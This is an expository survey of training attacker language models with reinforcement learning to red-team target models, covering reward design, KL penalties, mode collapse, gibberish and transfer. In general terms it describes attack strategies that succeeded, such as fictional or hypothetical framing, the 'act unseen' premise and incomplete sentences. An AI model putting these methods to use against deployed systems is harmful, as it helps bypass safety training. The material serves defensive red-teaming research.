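# Reinforcement-learned attacker models in red-teaming: keeping their prompts readable and testing whether they transfer

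## The attacker, the target and the judge

Red-teaming a language model means looking for prompts that make it respond badly, so that its developers can fix the problem before the public encounters it. Human testers were the first to do this and still do much of it, but they are slow and expensive, and they try only the prompts they think of. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a second language model to search for these prompts. One of its methods was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes text, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to write the kind of text that earned higher rewards.

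At least one large company has since used this idea in developing its products. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI used an attacker of that name to train GPT-5.6 to resist attack. OpenAI trained the attacker with computation on the scale of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. Two difficulties remain. During training, an attacker tends to drift towards text that no person would write or towards repeating one trick. The prompts it finds may also work only on the model it was trained against.

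### One round of training

The setup has three parts. The attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and the judge scores whether the answers are harmful.

In each round, the attacker receives a short instruction and writes a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The target reads the prompt and responds. The judge reads both and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the response is harmful, which is used as the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts that scored well compared with the rest more likely and the others less likely. In the basic design, the target and the judge stay fixed throughout training.

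The tester only needs to send text to the target and read its responses, without seeing its internals, so the method also works on a model behind a commercial interface. The judge doesn't have to be a language model. Perez and colleagues give the example of a short program that checks whether a response contains a social security number. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a hate-speech classifier for targets without safety training and Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, for targets with it. A target may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next, so they scored several responses to each prompt and averaged the results.

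The attacker can be far smaller than its target. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model of 137 million parameters against Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model about fifty times its size. They report 196 prompts that drew responses a classifier scored as toxic. In one of the four exchanges they print, the target politely responds that the user cannot have a medical career because the user is a language model. The classifier put the probability of toxicity at 94%, though few readers would call this absurd response toxic.

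Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker can earn its reward by fooling the judge instead of exposing a weakness in the target. The attack success rate is the share of prompts whose responses the judge marks as harmful, usually with a score above 0.5, so it depends on both the target and the judge.

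Some newer designs train more than the attacker. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), the attacker, the target and the judge all learn, and GPT-Red practised against a population of targets that were learning to resist it. Lee and Hong and their colleagues use a fixed target, which makes it easier to see what the attacker has learned.

### What the attacker maximises

Lee and colleagues write the usual objective as follows:

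$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x),\; y \sim p_\phi(y \mid x)}\big[\,p_\psi(c=1 \mid x, y)\,\big] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The prompt is $x$ and the target's response to it is $y$. The attacker is $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights that training may change. The target is $p_\phi$, the judge is $p_\psi$, and $c=1$ is the verdict "harmful". $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the attacker's prompts and the target's responses, so the first term is the average reward. The second term is the KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It lowers the objective when the attacker moves away from the reference model, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Hong and colleagues use the same objective, with the attacker's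 instruction as an additional variable.

The reference model is a frozen language model used as the standard for ordinary text. If the attacker began as GPT-2, the reference model is a copy of GPT-2 with its original weights.

A language model gives each token a probability given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, and the natural logarithm of that product is the text's log-likelihood. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the log-likelihood is about −4.2. If each token instead had a probability of 1/1000, as in a string of random fragments, the log-likelihood would be about −20.7. The closer the log-likelihood is to zero, the more probable the text is under the model.

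Long texts get lower log-likelihoods simply because they have more tokens. Perplexity corrects for length: it is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_{<t}$ the tokens before the $t$-th. The first text above has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step; the second has a perplexity of 1,000. As Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns, the value depends on how a model cuts text into tokens. A perplexity of 40 under one model and 60 under another cannot be set side by side.

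The KL penalty compares two log-likelihoods of the same prompt, one under the attacker and one under the reference model, and averages the difference over the attacker's output:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big].$$

If the attacker is a hundred times as likely as the reference model to write a prompt, the log ratio for that prompt is log 100, or about 4.6. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.23, while the reward is at most 1.

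Fluency is how far a prompt reads as text a person might write, and likelihood under a reference model only approximates it. Lee and colleagues print three prompts that the judge scored close to the maximum. All three are grammatical sentences, but on the part of the reward that measures likelihood under the reference model, one scored about −26 and the others about −83 and −88. The two low scorers are longer, which explains some of the gap, and they also combine words in unexpected ways. A training method that relies on this score will steer the attacker away from some prompts that a person could have typed.

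### Two goals, and two faults

The objective above trains the attacker to maximise reward. Suppose that only three prompts work, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and ignore the penalty. An attacker that always writes the first prompt already gets the maximum reward, so writing the second as well would not increase it. GFlowNet training, which Lee and colleagues applied to red-teaming, instead aims to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, so that $p_\theta(x) = R(x)/Z$, where $R(x)$ is the reward of a prompt and $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all prompts. The three prompts would then come up 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the time. This method is designed to produce varied prompts, but Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) caution in *Stable-GFlowNet* that in practice the training is unstable and can also narrow to a few prompts.

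That narrowing is mode collapse, in which the attacker produces a handful of near-identical prompts. It differs from unnatural text, though people often confuse the two and they sometimes occur together. A reader can spot unnatural text in a single prompt but can detect collapse only by comparing many. For example, an attacker might ask the same thing in ten thousand polite, grammatical questions. Each would have low perplexity and pass for human writing, but the tester would learn about only one weakness. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize evaluations built on such attackers for repeatedly testing near-duplicates of one attack.

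Collapse therefore has to be measured separately. A common measure of diversity turns each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and takes the average distance between pairs of vectors. A value near zero means that the prompts have nearly the same meaning. When Beutel and colleagues trained an attacker on the judge's score with no reward for variety, it succeeded 96% of the time and its prompts had a diversity of 0.02. Without this training, the same starting model, prompted with an example, succeeded 1% of the time and had a diversity of 0.24.

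Part of the confusion comes from the KL penalty, which acts on both faults. Perez and colleagues say they added it to stop the attacker collapsing onto a single prompt, whereas Hong and colleagues describe it as a way to avoid gibberish. Both are right, as splitting the penalty in two makes clear:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(p_\theta) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big].$$

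$H$ is entropy, which measures how widely the attacker spreads its output and is zero when the attacker always writes the same thing. The first part of the penalty therefore discourages repetition, and the second discourages unlikely text. But the protection against repetition is weak. An attacker that always writes one prompt with a log-likelihood of −26 has a divergence of 26, and spreading its output evenly over a hundred equally likely prompts would lower that only to 21.4. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the difference is less than 0.05 of reward, so the attacker does better by repeating a single prompt if that prompt scores just 0.05 above the average of the hundred.

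*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compares several attackers trained from Qwen3-8B, an open model, and finds that the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks. The untrained model was still slightly more varied than the best of them. An explicit reward for diversity helped in some runs and made others collapse.

### Why testers want prompts they can read

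Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to find attacks automatically. Another is to optimise a string of characters directly, typically by following the gradients of an open model and attaching the result to a request as a suffix. The resulting strings are often unintelligible. Wallace and colleagues add that such methods often need access to the model's internals or a great many queries. Beutel and colleagues find these strings useful for learning the limits of a model's robustness, but distinguish them from their own work because real users, even hostile ones, are unlikely to type them.

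Perez and colleagues wanted test prompts to be well-formed language for the same reason, so that the failures would represent what users may meet. A customer could write an ordinary sentence that draws a harmful response, perhaps by accident. Similarly, Beutel and colleagues penalise length because real people are more likely to hit on a short, simple attack. High-perplexity text is also easy to filter.

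Readable prompts can also help people diagnose why a model failed. Perez and colleagues grouped the questions that had drawn offensive replies from a chatbot into a hundred clusters by wording. In one cluster, the questions invited the chatbot to imagine acting without rules or consequences, and it accepted the premise. The researchers could therefore recommend adding training examples in which one speaker rejects the other's premise. Random-looking strings would have shown that the chatbot could fail but given little hint of why.

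The last reason concerns safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse attacks found by red-teaming. Wallace and colleagues observe that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and stay vulnerable to others. This suggests that a model trained on garbled prompts may learn mainly to refuse garbled prompts, and Beutel and colleagues seek realistic attacks partly to use them in training. The direct evidence for this reason is weaker than the argument. Lee and colleagues trained copies of one target on prompts from six methods, and the copy trained on prompts from their own method best resisted other reinforcement-learned attackers. They credit the diversity of those prompts, and the comparison did not vary readability alone.

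### Transfer to other models

A prompt transfers when it also works on a model that the attacker never trained against. The model the attacker trained against is called the source target, and the transfer rate is the attack success rate of the same prompts on another model. If an attacker trained against model A writes 1,000 prompts and 300 of them draw harmful responses from model B, the transfer rate to B is 30%.

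Developers care about transfer partly because training an attacker takes time. Training one against Llama-2-7b-chat took Lee and colleagues from under two days to more than five, depending on the method, and a company that releases several models a year would rather not repeat that for each one. Wallace and colleagues want a "drop-in" red-teamer that can attack OpenAI's next model as well as its current ones. Lee and colleagues also suggest that when one prompt defeats several models, the models may share a weakness because their makers trained them on similar web data or by similar safety methods. If so, fixing one product would leave the others exposed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider could also misuse transfer by developing attacks on an open model and then using them against a commercial one.

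A transfer rate, in the strict sense, measures how often a fixed list of prompts succeeds when sent unchanged to a model that was not used to produce them. GPT-Red's success on unfamiliar models measures the attacker's ability to adapt, because GPT-Red can query a new target, see the result and revise its attack.

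## Why maximising a reward makes prompts unnatural or repetitive

Unnatural text and repetition both follow from the attacker's training objective. For any reward and penalty, we can work out which attacker would score highest. Training rarely reaches that optimum but moves towards it, so we can use it to predict the effects of longer training or a weaker penalty.

### The highest-scoring attacker

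Without a KL penalty, an attacker model earns no extra reward for varying its prompts, and it loses reward whenever it writes one that scores even slightly below the best. The optimal policy therefore puts all its probability on the best-scoring prompt, or on several if they tie.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this convergence on a single prompt "distribution collapse". They distinguish it from poor exploration and a flawed reward, which can make it worse. Even if an attacker had tried every possible prompt and its judge never made a mistake, it would still score highest by writing only one prompt. A red-teamer whose attacker repeats itself therefore can't assume that a longer search or a better judge would stop the repetition.

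The KL penalty changes the optimum. With $r(x)$ for the reward of prompt $x$, averaged over the target's responses, and $p$ for the attacker, the objective given earlier becomes

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[r(x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\log p(x) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big].$$

Since $r(x) = \lambda \log e^{r(x)/\lambda}$, the reward can move inside the second bracket:

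$$J(p) = -\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\log p(x) - \log\big(p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}\big)\Big].$$

The product $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$ is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all prompts do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, makes it one:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}, \qquad J(p) = -\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \lambda \log Z.$$

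The last term does not depend on the attacker. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $p^*$ are the same and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the one attacker that scores highest. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula by setting derivatives to zero. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies the formula with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

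Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalised objective as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, a starting belief about which texts are likely, and the reward is evidence that updates it. A larger weight $\lambda$ makes the evidence count for less, so the attacker stays closer to the reference model. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the exponential becomes so steep that the prior hardly matters, and the optimum approaches the single highest-reward prompt, as in the unpenalised case.

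### A fluent prompt against a garbled one

For two prompts $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels and the formula becomes a simple comparison:

$$\log \frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \big[\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\big] + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\lambda}.$$

In an invented example, a fluent prompt has a log-likelihood of −26 under the reference model and earns a reward of 0.80, while a garbled one has a log-likelihood of −83 and earns 0.95. The fluent prompt leads by 57 nats (natural-log units). The garbled prompt's extra reward of 0.15 is equivalent to $0.15/\lambda$ nats, so the garbled prompt overtakes the fluent one only when $0.15/\lambda$ exceeds 57, or when $\lambda$ is below about 0.0026.

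The penalty looks safe at almost any reasonable setting only if garbled prompts are considered one at a time. There are far more ways to write a garbled string than a sentence, and the probabilities of the garbled strings add up. Suppose that all the garbled strings with a reward of 0.95 together have 1/1,100 of the reference probability of all the fluent prompts with a reward of 0.80. The gap is then 7 nats instead of 57, and the threshold for $\lambda$ rises to 0.15/7, or about 0.021.

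A gap that small is plausible. If each garbled string has a log-likelihood of −83, there would have to be about 5 × 10²¹ of them for every fluent prompt. Appending five arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 to a fluent prompt gives about 3 × 10²³ variants, so only about one in sixty would need to earn the higher reward.

The table shows how much of the optimal attacker's output would be garbled in each comparison.

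| $\lambda$ | Worth of 0.15 extra reward | One garbled string against one fluent prompt | All garbled strings against all fluent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 nats | practically 0% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 7.5 nats | practically 0% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 15 nats | practically 0% | over 99.9% |
| 0.002 | 75 nats | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The last column goes from mostly fluent to almost entirely garbled within a fivefold change in $\lambda$, so a tester who lowers the penalty slightly to raise the success rate may see no harm at one setting and unreadable output at the next.

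The size of the garbled group also determines whether training can find such text. The starting attacker would write one particular string with a log-likelihood of −83 only about once in 10³⁶ attempts. But it would write some member of the garbled group once for every 1,100 successful fluent prompts, often enough that a long training run can find one.

The same formula produces repetition even when every prompt is fluent. Suppose two prompts are equally likely under the reference model and receive rewards of 0.95 and 0.90. The optimal attacker writes the higher-reward prompt 2.7 times as often as the other when $\lambda = 0.05$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\lambda = 0.005$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly notes that the optimum under a KL penalty gives some probability to every output the reference model could produce, and argues that this prevents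 mode collapse. But at $\lambda = 0.005$, a tester who draws a thousand prompts will probably never see the lower-reward one.

### How training gets there

The most basic cause of unnatural text is that the reward does not measure fluency. The judge scores harm, so if a change of wording leaves the harm score the same, only the penalty can lower the attacker's reward. Most arbitrary changes make a sentence less like ordinary writing, so wording that neither the harm score nor the penalty constrains tends to become less natural. Korbak and colleagues list other tasks where earlier researchers saw a model lose fluency and variety as it maximised a reward, including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

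The judge may also make the problem worse by rewarding nonsense. A classifier learns from examples of ordinary text, and its scores on text unlike those examples can be arbitrary. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers give gibberish scores of around 0.2 to 0.3, well below the 0.5 that usually counts as success. But training responds to differences between scores, so it can still favour gibberish when the attacker hardly ever succeeds and 0.25 may be the highest score it gets.

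A common training algorithm can reinforce a failed prompt as strongly as a successful one. The attacker writes 16 prompts for the same request. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each prompt's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and uses this scaled value to decide how strongly to reinforce the prompt. Suppose 15 fluent prompts fail and score 0.02, and a garbled prompt also fails but scores 0.25. The garbled prompt's scaled value is about 3.9. A successful prompt scoring 0.95 in its place would also have got 3.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If one of the fluent prompts had succeeded with 0.95, the garbled prompt's value would have dropped to 0.7. The false signal is therefore strongest when successes are rarest, typically at the start of training or against a well-defended target.

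Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) show in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* how much the choice of judge can matter. They trained attackers to draw false statements from a version of GPT-3 and compared two judges. One was trained on CREAK, an existing collection of claims labelled true or false. The other was trained on 20,000 sentences written by the target, which people had labelled as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither.

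Training with the CREAK judge appeared to succeed, as the judge rated 95% of the target's completions as false, up from 61% before the attack. But the completions showed no particular tendency to be untrue. They and the prompts were often toxic descriptions of violent events with no checkable claims, and Casper and colleagues also describe the text as nonsensical. The CREAK judge had only two labels, so it had to classify such text as either true or false. With the other judge, the attacker turned to American party politics, and the share of completions rated false rose from 30% to 74%. Some of these completions were also incoherent, but they did touch on common subjects of misinformation. The other judge had a third label, but its training sentences also came from a different source, so the comparison does not show which difference helped.

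A third cause is the order in which the attacker discovers successful prompts. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the attacker writes, so it reinforces each prompt in proportion to how often that prompt already comes up. Suppose two prompts both earn a reward of 0.9 and all others earn nothing. At first, the attacker writes the first prompt 10% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. The first therefore gets a hundred times as much reinforcement, and its lead grows even though it is no better. Once the attacker's average reward is close to 0.9, neither prompt scores much above the average, so the lead stops changing.

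*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards a narrow range of outcomes, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare outcomes count for as much as common ones. It deals with reinforcement learning in general, but *Active Attacks* (2025) similarly argues that training attacker models simply to maximise a toxicity score would lead them to exploit a few high-reward kinds of prompt. Hong and colleagues had already responded to this problem by adding rewards for novelty.

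Repetitive prompts and unreadable prompts can have different causes. The first prompts to succeed are usually fairly ordinary text, because that is what the starting model readily writes. Reinforcing them produces an attacker that repeats itself in readable sentences. Unreadable prompts become dominant only if something rewards them, most likely a judge that mistakenly gives them partial credit.

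### Three experiments

Perez and colleagues measured variety at three strengths of the KL penalty. Their attacker was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot built on the same model. The untrained attacker first wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew offensive replies. The researchers fine-tuned it on the successful questions, then applied reinforcement learning at each penalty strength, using the fine-tuned model as the reference. For comparison, they tested questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

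| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
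| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how closely the wording of each question matches that of the others, so higher values mean more repetition. At a KL weight of 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as varied as they had been after supervised fine-tuning, and it had a higher success rate than the human adversaries. Lowering the weight to 0.35 doubled its success rate and almost halved the share of distinct sequences. One would expect such an abrupt change from the formula for the optimum. At the lowest weight, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

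The questions were still fluent. Besides the penalty, it helped that the attacker had been fine-tuned on fluent questions, that any output without a question mark received a reward of −3, and that 64 of the model's 80 layers stayed frozen throughout reinforcement learning.

Casper and colleagues used a far smaller attacker, GPT-2-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. Their reward combined the judge's confidence that the target's completion was harmful with a diversity bonus based on the distances in meaning between the prompts in a batch, and neither part measured fluency.

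With both parts in place, two attackers trained to draw toxic text from GPT-2-xl succeeded 31% of the time on average, whereas less than 1% of the target's unprompted output was toxic. When the researchers removed the diversity bonus, the attacker's prompts shrank to little more than the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions was toxic. In the experiment on false statements, the attacker trained without the bonus wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

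The formula alone does not explain the result with GPT-2-xl. The highest-scoring attacker might repeat itself, but its prompts would work, whereas this attacker's prompts were repetitive, unnatural and completely ineffective. It may have become stuck early on prompts that scored slightly better than similar ones, or it may have found text that the training judge overrated. The ablation does not show which happened, but it does show that a diversity bonus can make an attacker effective as well as less repetitive. Even with the bonus, the prompts contained repeated words and broken phrases, and Casper and colleagues could not say whether these were part of the attack or by-products of training.

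Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed a more recent attacker through three training runs. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model trained to follow instructions. The target, the smaller Phi-4-mini, learned to refuse its attacks over 12 rounds, in each of which the attacker trained twice and the target once. The attacker's reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with a KL weight of 0.005. After each of its 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests absent from its training. Tava then measured the average distance in meaning between prompts for the same request.

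By the end of training, the attackers in the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained model's spread. The success rate of their first prompt for a request, measured against the original, untrained target, rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two of the runs, the spread first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, and it was not clearly below 75% of that value until after the fifteenth update. Someone who checked for repetition after a few updates would have found more variety than at the start.

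Part of the measured decline comes from prompt length, which roughly doubled in two runs. Longer prompts tend to lie closer together on this measure even before training. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the three figures were 71%, 68% and 72%, with more uncertainty.

The attackers also still used more than one approach. Requests presented as fiction or as a hypothetical grew from 14% of successful attacks in the earliest updates to 63% in the latest. At the last update, they made up 79% of successes in one run but only 32% in another, where three other approaches had fairly similar shares. Between 13% and 21% of the comparisons at the end were between near-duplicates. This narrowing is much milder than in the two older experiments, but Tava ran no version with a fixed target, so it is unclear how much of it the changing target caused.

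Invalid attacks never exceeded 2.9% at any checkpoint, but the validity check did not test readability. An attack counted as valid if it had at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters and did not open with a stock refusal, so 200 characters of gibberish would have passed. The share of successes automatically labelled as disguised requests, such as encoded or misspelt ones, fell from 0.6% to 0.1%, which is an indirect sign that the attacker did not drift towards gibberish. But those labels are only approximate, and Tava collected no human ratings of the prompts.

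### Which fault appears when

The experiments suggest that small, older attacker models with few constraints drift into gibberish, whereas current instruction-tuned models may produce a narrower range of prompts that remain readable. A plausible reason is that training can only reinforce text the attacker produces, and a model trained extensively to write helpful, well-formed answers will rarely produce garbled text by chance.

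But size and instruction tuning cannot be the whole explanation. Perez and colleagues' attacker stayed fluent in 2022, although it used Gopher, a pretrained model without instruction tuning. Kwon and colleagues saw very different failures in attackers that all started from Qwen2.5-1.5B. With GFlowNet training and no constraint on fluency, the attacker ended in gibberish and found no successful attacks. With PPO, a standard reward-maximising algorithm, 91.7% of its 1,024 prompts succeeded, but after clustering by meaning these amounted to only 3 unique attacks. The starting model was the same, so the training method and the reward must have made the difference.

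The GFlowNet result also shows that giving up maximisation does not by itself keep prompts readable. An attacker that samples in proportion to reward should write a garbled string a quarter as often as a real attack if the string gets a quarter of the reward. Garbled strings outnumber real attacks by far more than four to one, so most of its prompts would then be garbled. Sampling this way counters repetition, but it still needs some measure of fluency in case the judge gives nonsense partial credit.

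We also can't rank the experiments by the strength of their penalties, because the published weights are on different scales. Perez and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.3 and the reward part of the loss the remaining 0.7. Their reward was $-\log(1 - s)$, where $s$ is the judge's score. This reward has no upper limit, and raising $s$ from 0.98 to 0.99 adds as much as raising it from 0 to 0.5. Tava's algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for a pass-or-fail reward. Its penalty weight of 0.005 therefore corresponds to roughly 0.0025 or less on the scale of the raw reward, which is very weak. The pass-or-fail reward may have done more than the penalty to keep prompts readable, since a garbled prompt that failed scored zero like any other failure.

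Wallace and colleagues found that preliminary versions of GPT-Red, the largest attacker of all, often settled on a narrow class of strategies when they trained against a single target. Attackers were more likely to collapse in this way when the target stayed fixed than when it trained too. The paper gives no figures for either observation, but they indicate that frontier attackers can still become repetitive. The results do not show whether the attacker's prompts would remain readable without a filter, because the system rejects any jailbreak that does not resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

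The repetition half of the contrast is therefore better supported. Attackers of every size, from GPT-2-large to GPT-Red, came to produce a narrower range of prompts, although the degree varied widely. Gibberish depends at least as much on the reward as on the attacker. It appears when the judge rewards nonsense and neither the penalty nor a filter removes that reward, and a capable starting model probably makes it rarer. No experiment here changed the attacker's size or instruction tuning while keeping the judge, the penalty and the algorithm the same. Until one does, a team using a current model as its attacker should expect repetition and has no good reason to assume fluency without measuring it.

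## Keeping prompts readable during training

A judge that scores only harm doesn't reward readability, so the designer has to add a fluency term to the attacker's reward. Some terms use the reference model's log-likelihoods, some use a separate classifier, and one compares the prompt with an example. Some keep raising the reward as the text becomes more ordinary, while others only require the prompt to score above a threshold.

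### The KL penalty and the reference factor

The KL penalty is the oldest of these terms and needs the fewest resources, since it requires only a frozen copy of the attacker as a reference model, with no labelled data or extra classifier. But its strength depends on a single weight, $\lambda$. Hong and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.001$. At that weight, a garbled prompt that is 57 nats less likely than a fluent one under the reference model loses only about 0.057 of reward, so a small error by the judge can cancel the loss. A larger weight gives more protection against garbled prompts but also limits the attacker. When they tried several weights on an attacker that completed the openings of film reviews, higher weights made its prompts more varied but drew fewer toxic responses. No weight matched their own method, which added rewards for novelty, on both measures.

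GFlowNet training samples prompts in proportion to their reward, so a designer can instead multiply the reference likelihood into the reward. Kwon and colleagues write this as

$$R_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\alpha}\, R(x)^{\beta},$$

where the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much fluency and harm each count. An attacker trained on this product should write an unlikely prompt only rarely, however well it works.

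Likelihoods vary far more than judges' scores. Suppose both exponents are 1 and every token has a log-likelihood of −2. A harmless prompt of 13 tokens has a total of −26 and a score of 0.01, and a perfect attack of 20 tokens has a total of −40 and a score of 1. The attacker should then write the harmless prompt about 12,000 times as often as the attack, although the two are equally fluent per token. With $\beta$ raised to 5, it should write the attack about 8,300 times as often as the harmless prompt. The exponents therefore need careful tuning, and any setting still favours short prompts.

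Kwon and colleagues object that weighting by the reference model's likelihood distorts the distribution a GFlowNet should learn and confines the attacker to text the reference model would write anyway. They consider the KL penalty useful in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the best attacker under that penalty also samples in proportion to the reference likelihood times a function of the reward. Their objection should therefore apply to a strong KL penalty too.

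### A gibberish classifier

A reference model gives a low likelihood to anything unusual, including a well-formed question on an odd subject. A classifier trained to recognise gibberish can in principle tell the two apart. Hong and colleagues added one when they trained attackers to write instructions for chatbots, because they wanted the prompts to look like something a user would type. If $g(x)$ is the classifier's probability that a prompt is gibberish, the reward becomes

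$$r(x) - g(x),$$

with the KL penalty kept alongside. The classifier was a public model whose documentation lists random characters, strings of unrelated words and ungrammatical sentences as kinds of gibberish.

This penalty runs from 0 to 1, like the judge's score, so a prompt that is certainly gibberish is penalized as much as a perfect attack is rewarded. Unlike a summed log-likelihood, it doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

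The classifier has the same weakness as the judge. The attacker trains against the classifier's score, so it will find text that the classifier wrongly accepts if such text increases its reward. Hong and colleagues found the penalty easy to satisfy and report that most of the generated text was not gibberish, but they measured this with the same classifier they used in training. Their attacker also learned to send incomplete sentences to Dolly-v2-7B, an open chatbot that tended to continue them instead of treating them as instructions. Such prompts are readable, and a person could type one by accident, but they are not the kind of complete instruction that Hong and colleagues had set out to imitate.

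### Fluency as a constraint

Subtracting $g(x)$ also gives the attacker a reason to lower the gibberish probability from 0.05 to 0.01, which no tester needs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, set limits instead. Their attacker maximises the novelty of its prompts, with an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, while keeping the average gibberish probability below one limit and the average harm score above another:

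$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{novelty, entropy and KL terms}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \le d_g, \quad \mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] \ge d_h.$$

Here $h$ is the judge's score for the target's response, and $d_g$ and $d_h$ are the limits. The designer chooses these limits, which have a plain meaning, and training adjusts a penalty weight for each one. For example, the gibberish weight rises while the prompts are too garbled on average and falls, but never below zero, once they satisfy the limit. With a limit of 0.1, a batch average of 0.3 and a step size of 0.5, an update would raise the weight by 0.1.

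The harm limit worked as intended. When Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the attack success rates were 49%, 69% and 87%. But with the fixed weight that Hong and colleagues used, success dropped sharply against better-defended targets.

The evidence for treating gibberish as a limit is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues compared their attacker, which uses the limit, with a version that subtracted the gibberish probability from the reward. Diversity of wording was 0.834 with the limit and 0.811 with the subtraction, and diversity of meaning was 0.391 and 0.385. They call this a slight improvement, but the stated errors are about as large as the differences or larger. The comparison also measured only variety and success, so it can't show which version wrote more readable prompts.

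A limit on the average also lets an attacker keep a minority of unreadable prompts. If nine prompts in a batch have a gibberish probability of 0 and the tenth has a probability of 1, the average is 0.1 and the batch satisfies the limit. Training would reward the attacker for keeping the unreadable prompts if they fooled the judge. A tester who cares about each prompt would have to apply the limit to each one separately.

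### Resemblance to an example

Beutel and colleagues took a less direct approach. They first had a language model produce thousands of specific goals for an attacker, each with a plainly worded example request. These examples hardly ever worked, but they were varied and read like ordinary instructions. The attacker received one in its own prompt and earned part of its reward for staying close to it:

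$$R_{\mathrm{example}}(x) = s\big(\cos(\phi(x), \phi(x_0))\big),$$

where $x_0$ is the example, $\phi$ turns a text into a vector representing its meaning, and $s$ is an S-shaped function that rescales the similarity.

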